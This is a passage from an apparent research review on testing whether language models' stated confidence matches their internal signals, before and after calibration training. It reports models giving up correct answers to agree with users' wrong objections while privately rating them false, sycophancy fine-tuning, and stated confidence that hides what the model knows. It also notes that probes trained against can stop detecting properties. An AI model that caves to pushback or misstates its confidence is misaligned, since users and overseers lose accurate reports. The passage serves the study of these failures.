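Averages also hide large changes on individual questions. When a message contradicting the model with a wrong answer made it abandon a right one, P(True) fell by 0.85 on average. The model seems to have adopted answers it still rated as probably false, which looks more like compliance than a change of mind. P(True) also still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.85 before the message and 0.86 after. The token score's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while that of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73.

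These details may not hold for other models. Among the models with usable confidence values, only Qwen2.5-7B stated less confidence after all four messages, and Phi-4 stated more after each. The probe's output rose on errors that Qwen2.5-7B repeated, even for questions absent from the probe's training data. Llama-3-8B showed the same effect, but the effect didn't hold up in four other models. Tran labels the comparison of signals exploratory, and the results supported neither hypothesis in the original preregistration.

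Calibration scores under pushback also depend on the prompts. In Tran's test, persuasion toward a wrong answer lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence from 0.50 to 0.38. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, used different persuasive messages on the same model and dataset and found that ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.58. Before the persuasion, Tran's model was also oddly underconfident, stating 28% confidence on average when its accuracy was 59%.

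Across the nine combinations of model and dataset that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested, persuasion raised the ECE of stated confidence by an average of 11 percentage points and the ECE of sampling consistency by about 4. This suggests that consistency adjusted better to the loss of accuracy, but ECE can't show whether the two signals changed on the same questions.

### Drift without disagreement

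Stated confidence can also change when the user doesn't object. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) tested whether it shifts as a model builds on its own earlier replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each answered 15 questions, followed by four requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?"

Claude's stated confidence fell by 3.2 points on average (p = 0.029), almost entirely on open-ended questions. The other two models changed by less than 1 point on average, which was not significant. None of the three changed on factual questions, where stated confidence was already close to 100%. One follow-up asked what the model was most and least confident about, which could itself have lowered stated confidence.

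The study's calibration results are hard to trust. In a control condition, the researcher asked the same question five times in separate conversations, and Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 the first time to 0.005 the second. Gemini had no memory of its earlier attempts, so a difference in scoring or noise in the small sample is a more likely explanation than Harshavardhan's, which is that Gemini improved naturally and that a continuing conversation prevents such improvement. The study also didn't measure any internal signal, so Claude's drop in stated confidence could be a real loss of certainty or a change in how it reports confidence.

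### What about models with calibration training?

None of these studies tested a model that had been through calibration training, and there appears to be no published test of such a model under pushback. Good calibration on ordinary questions gives little reason to expect good calibration under pushback. RLCR, for example, bases its reward on the confidence stated with the first answer, so it doesn't teach the model what confidence to state after "Are you sure?"

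The nearest attempt is MTCal, from Zhang, Li and colleagues. It trains a probe on conversations with and without persuasion to predict, at each turn, the accuracy of answers with similar token scores. After persuasion, MTCal's ECE was between 2% and 9%, compared with 20% to 58% for stated confidence. Some of this gain may come from learning how far persuasion lowers accuracy on average. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, MTCal's Brier score was 0.200, only a little better than the token score's 0.222. MTCal doesn't change the language model, so its stated confidence doesn't improve.

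In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in roughly the opposite direction, rewarding it for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. On 1,000 exam questions, its token-based confidence had an ECE of 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model and 0.099 for a copy fine-tuned on correct answers. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41), so the experiment doesn't demonstrate that sycophancy fine-tuning causes calibration to collapse.

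Sahoo also argues that the sycophantic model kept some miscalibration that rescaling couldn't remove, because its ECE afterwards was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the copy trained on correct answers. But the original model's ECE was higher than both, at 0.060. The training may have been too weak, since the original model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test questions also contained no pushback and didn't ask for stated confidence, so they couldn't be used to test whether the training had changed how either signal responds to a user's objection.

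## How can the tests be combined before and after training?

No published study appears to have run all of these tests on one model before and after calibration training. A workable plan, which combines methods from separate studies and isn't an established standard, has five steps:

1. Save the original model, and fix the questions, prompts and correctness rule before training starts.
2. Divide the test questions between topics that appear in the training data and topics that don't.
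3. Measure stated confidence and every available internal signal on the original model, the trained model and two control models.
4. Repeat the main measurements in a format that the training didn't use.
5. Repeat them after a user challenges the answer.

Researchers can add a format or a challenge later, but they can't recover an original model they didn't save. A correctness rule they choose after seeing the results is also hard to trust.

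### What to fix before training

The correctness rule has to specify how a program parses the model's replies, because training can change their format. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with "Answer: C" before training, and with a lower-case letter and the text of the option afterwards, so each version needed its own parser. The copy trained on shuffled confidence targets mostly wrote long explanations, and only 66 of its 498 replies could be parsed. The study reports 77.4% accuracy for the trained model and 56.1% for the shuffled copy. These percentages match whole numbers of questions only if the study excluded the replies that couldn't be parsed, so the 56.1% appears to mean 37 right answers out of 66. Researchers should decide in advance how to count such replies, and report how many each model produced.

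Software settings can also affect token scores. Kim and Kang found that Qwen3.5-9B's scores changed with the padding added when a model processes several questions at once, so they scored its answers one at a time.

Yax and colleagues split their questions by topic, choosing training and test topics on which the models had similar accuracy. Otherwise, a change in calibration on unfamiliar topics might only reflect their difficulty. A test of residual disagreement also needs new questions from the familiar topics, to show how the model does on material close to its training data. Probes need their own labelled questions, separate from those used for calibration training and testing.

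*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* suggests training the model to repeat the original model's answer word for word and then state a confidence, so that calibration training doesn't change the answers. If this works, changes in stated confidence can't come from changes in the answers. The design suits an experiment better than a product because it also prevents the model from improving its answers.

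### Measuring both versions

Each version of the model should score its own answers and the other version's. Researchers should also apply both the old and the refitted probe to both models, which gives four combinations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows why all four matter. It fine-tuned a model to adopt 30 personas and scored statements with a probe fitted to the original model and with one fitted to each persona.

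| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned models | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Comparing the original model and its probe with the fine-tuned models and their probes shows a fall of 0.715. Changing the probe accounts for more than half of that fall (0.395 on average), even though the two kinds of probe pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.97.

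The same crossing can show which signal moved when stated confidence and sampling consistency come to agree. Here are invented correlations on a fixed set of questions and answers:

| | Original model's consistency | Trained model's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Trained model's stated confidence | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The correlation between stated confidence and answer consistency rose from 0.30 in the original model to 0.45 in the trained model. Pairing the trained model's stated confidence with the original model's consistency gives a correlation of only 0.33, while pairing the original model's stated confidence with the trained model's consistency gives 0.41. Most of the rise therefore came from a change in how consistently the model answers.

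The untrained format should change more than the scale, so comparing two questions or choosing whether to defer is better than giving letter grades. The challenge should include the control conversation and the messages with evidence described earlier.

### Keep one internal signal out of training

Researchers can't verify the result of training with the same signal they used as the training target. If training penalizes the distance between stated confidence and sampling consistency, a small distance afterwards shows that the model has learned to predict its consistency, perhaps from cues in the question, such as rare names, that tend to occur with inconsistent answers. Researchers should therefore reserve at least one internal signal for testing and not use it to train the model, choose settings or decide when to stop training.

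The held-out signal also has to draw on different information from the target. In multiple-choice questions, token scores and consistency can both come from the same option probabilities, so neither is much of a check on the other, and a probe for correctness is a better choice. If the target was a probe's output, sampling consistency is a better check than a second probe, which would use the same hidden states. A second probe fitted on other questions is still better than no check.

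Methods such as RLCR train on correctness, so all the internal signals remain available for testing. For these methods, ECE and the Brier score are the measures closest to the training target.

Research on other properties supports the precaution. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a probe kept fixed as a training target can become unreliable, while a freshly fitted probe can still detect the property in the trained model. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, compared training probes with held-out and refitted ones and found that refitting often recovered good detection. But a probe used in training doesn't always become unreliable. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and those probes still ranked outputs well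 when applied to the trained model.

None of these studies trained verbalized confidence. The risk may be smaller for a method like the one in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, where the probe supplies the confidence targets. If researchers record those targets before training, the model can't reduce its loss by changing the probe's output. But its hidden states may still shift as a side effect, and it can learn the targets from surface cues.

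### Two control models

A set of tests that has never detected a bad model gives little reassurance when a new model passes. Researchers can check the tests on two models they have deliberately trained the wrong way.

The topic-average control learns to state only the original model's average accuracy on each topic. If the original model gets 70% of biology questions right, the target is 70% for every biology question. This is plausible, since *ConfTuner* describes earlier training that mapped whole categories of questions to fixed confidence values. The control should be well calibrated on familiar topics but fail the tests of item-level agreement within topics. If it passes them, the topic labels are too broad or the tests are too weak, and a pass by the real model is little evidence of item-level agreement.

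The shuffled control uses the same confidence labels as the real training, but researchers shuffle them among the questions within each topic. Each label appears as often as in the real training and in the same format, but has no link to the individual question. The control shows how much of the result comes from fine-tuning, format and topic alone, including any change in the answers and internal signals. For reinforcement learning, researchers can shuffle the correctness values used in the confidence penalty and leave the reward for the answer unchanged.

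Suppose that for half of the questions in one topic, a model has a 90% chance of being right, and for the rest it has a 50% chance. The table shows what three perfectly trained versions would score.

| Version | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 90% or 50%, matching the question | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Topic-average control | Always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
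| Shuffled control | 90% or 50% at random | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The shuffled control behaves this way if it learns to imitate the written numbers. If it is trained to minimize squared error instead, it does best by stating the average label for the topic, so the two controls end up alike.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shuffled its targets across all questions. This also broke the link between topic and confidence, so the control can't rule out topic cues as the source of the gain. Both the real and the shuffled model reached a training loss of about 0.11, so the loss didn't show that only the real one had learned anything useful for new questions.

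The topic-average control may well pass some tests of a new format, because it can choose correctly between a question from an easy topic and one from a hard topic using only the topic averages. Comparisons should therefore include many pairs of questions from the same topic.

Researchers also need a check for false alarms. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model. To apply this to residual disagreement, researchers can run the whole procedure twice on the original model. If the tests show a change in agreement between the two runs, the likely cause is random variation or a mistake in the procedure.

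### How many questions are enough?

The usual 95% interval for a correlation r over n questions starts with Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.42 over 1,000 questions, z is 0.448 and its standard error is 0.032. The interval for z runs from 0.386 to 0.510, which converts back to correlations of about 0.37 to 0.47. The interval for a rank correlation is slightly wider but rounds to the same values. With 250 questions the interval would be 0.31 to 0.52, and with 4,000 it would be 0.39 to 0.45.

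Splitting the questions by topic quickly reduces this precision. If the 1,000 questions cover ten topics equally, the interval for a single topic is 0.24 to 0.57. Subtracting each topic's average and then pooling all the questions keeps most of the precision.

Before-and-after comparisons need an interval for the difference. If the correlation was 0.34 before training, its own interval over 1,000 questions is 0.28 to 0.39, which overlaps with the interval for 0.42. Yet the difference would be statistically significant even if the two versions had answered separate sets of questions. Because they answer the same ones, researchers should use a paired bootstrap:

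1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 test questions, allowing repeats.
2. For each drawn question, take the results from both versions of the model.
3. Calculate the correlation for each version and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Some questions produce unusual results in both versions, and pairing cancels much of that shared variation. If the sampling errors of the two correlations are themselves correlated at 0.5, detecting a rise from 0.34 to 0.42 takes about 900 questions instead of roughly 1,800.

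All the paraphrases, repeated answers and challenges that belong to one question should stay together in each draw. Ten paraphrases of a question aren't ten independent questions, and treating them as such makes the standard error too small by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 3. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites work in which correctly clustered errors were more than three times the usual ones.

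Averaging over repeated measurements also reduces noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired difference in accuracy was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one prediction per question, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive training checkpoints. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against changing the sampling temperature to reduce noise. In tests of sampling consistency, changing the temperature would also change the quantity being measured.

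The bootstrap doesn't account for differences between training runs. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, the AUROC of stated confidence over six runs varied by ±0.011 for Llama and ±0.022 for Qwen. An AUROC gap of 0.02 between a trained model and its control could be due to chance if each comes from a single run, so researchers should train both several times.

Researchers can state beforehand how small a change they would ignore, for example 0.10 in the correlation, because an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that nothing changed. An interval from −0.02 to 0.06 then supports the claim that agreement stayed about the same, while one from −0.05 to 0.20 is inconclusive because it includes changes larger than 0.10. Researchers should also name one main comparison in advance, because four signals, two formats and two groups of topics make 16 comparisons, each of which could produce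 a false positive.

### From results to readings

Most of the patterns below combine several measurements.

| Result after training | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence agrees with all the signals, including a held-out one, on both groups of topics and in a new format | The tests find no residual disagreement | Whether a cue shared by all the signals explains the agreement |
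| Stated confidence is calibrated, but an internal signal still adds information | The stated number leaves out information about correctness | Whether the information was available in a single pass before the model stated the number |
| Agreement appears only in the trained format | The model learned a response pattern or a link specific to that format | Whether a copy trained directly on the new format can learn it |
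| The signals agree because the internal signal weakened | The answers or hidden states changed, and reporting may not have improved | Whether the trained model's stated confidence follows the original model's signal |
| Stated confidence agrees with the training target but not with a held-out signal | The model learned to predict the target | Whether the held-out signal predicts correctness on these questions |
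| Results match those of the topic-average control | The model states how hard the topic is for it | Whether a finer division into topics changes the result |
| The signals rank the questions alike but differ in level | The stated number is on the wrong scale | Whether rescaling on separate questions closes the gap |
| The signals agree until a user objects | The agreement depends on the conversation | Which signal moved, and whether the objection contained evidence |

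A model can fit several rows at once. For example, its stated confidence might leave out information on every topic and also fail to carry over to a new format. The row about scale requires checking directly that the signals rank the questions alike. Nearly equal AUROCs, like those in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, don't establish this.

The interpretation of a weakened signal also depends on how it weakened. Suppose the AUROC of sampling consistency falls from 0.80 to 0.65, while the AUROC of stated confidence stays at 0.65. The internal signal may then add nothing to stated confidence after training, although it did before. If so, the disagreement has disappeared because the model lost a useful signal, and stated confidence is no more informative to users than it was before.

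The conclusion in the first row requires the strongest evidence because it depends on several differences being small. A wide interval around zero isn't enough to show that any of them is small, and the two controls must have failed the same tests.

### When only outputs are available

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, name hidden token scores and the computation needed for repeated sampling as practical barriers to measuring confidence. Researchers who see only a model's outputs have sampling consistency as their only internal signal, but they can still carry out much of the plan. They can test whether consistency adds information beyond stated confidence, swap the answers, change the format and challenge the model.

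Combining the tests quickly increases the number of answers to sample. Twenty samples for each of 1,000 questions on two versions of a model make 40,000 answers. Sampling again after an objection and after a neutral request would add 80,000. Running the challenge on only 250 of the questions would reduce the added answers to 20,000, but with the wider interval given above.

If sampling consistency still improves predictions of correctness over stated confidence alone, that is good evidence that the stated number leaves out information, and the test doesn't require access to hidden states. Agreement between consistency and stated confidence is less informative, because sampling can't reveal errors that the model repeats every time. Outsiders also usually don't know what the developer used as a training target. If the target was sampling consistency, they have no held-out internal signal, and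 agreement shows only that the training generalized to their questions.

Instead of using a probe, researchers can estimate P(True) by asking the model in 20 new conversations whether an answer is right. This is closer to another elicitation format than to an internal signal, because the model is again reporting on itself. It can expose inconsistent reports, but it would share any bias that affects all of the model's self-assessments.

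The original model may also be unavailable. An earlier public release is a poor substitute because it probably differs in much more than calibration training. Without the original, researchers can still measure the gap between stated confidence and consistency in the current model, but they can't tell whether training reduced the gap, created it, or closed it by making the answers less consistent.
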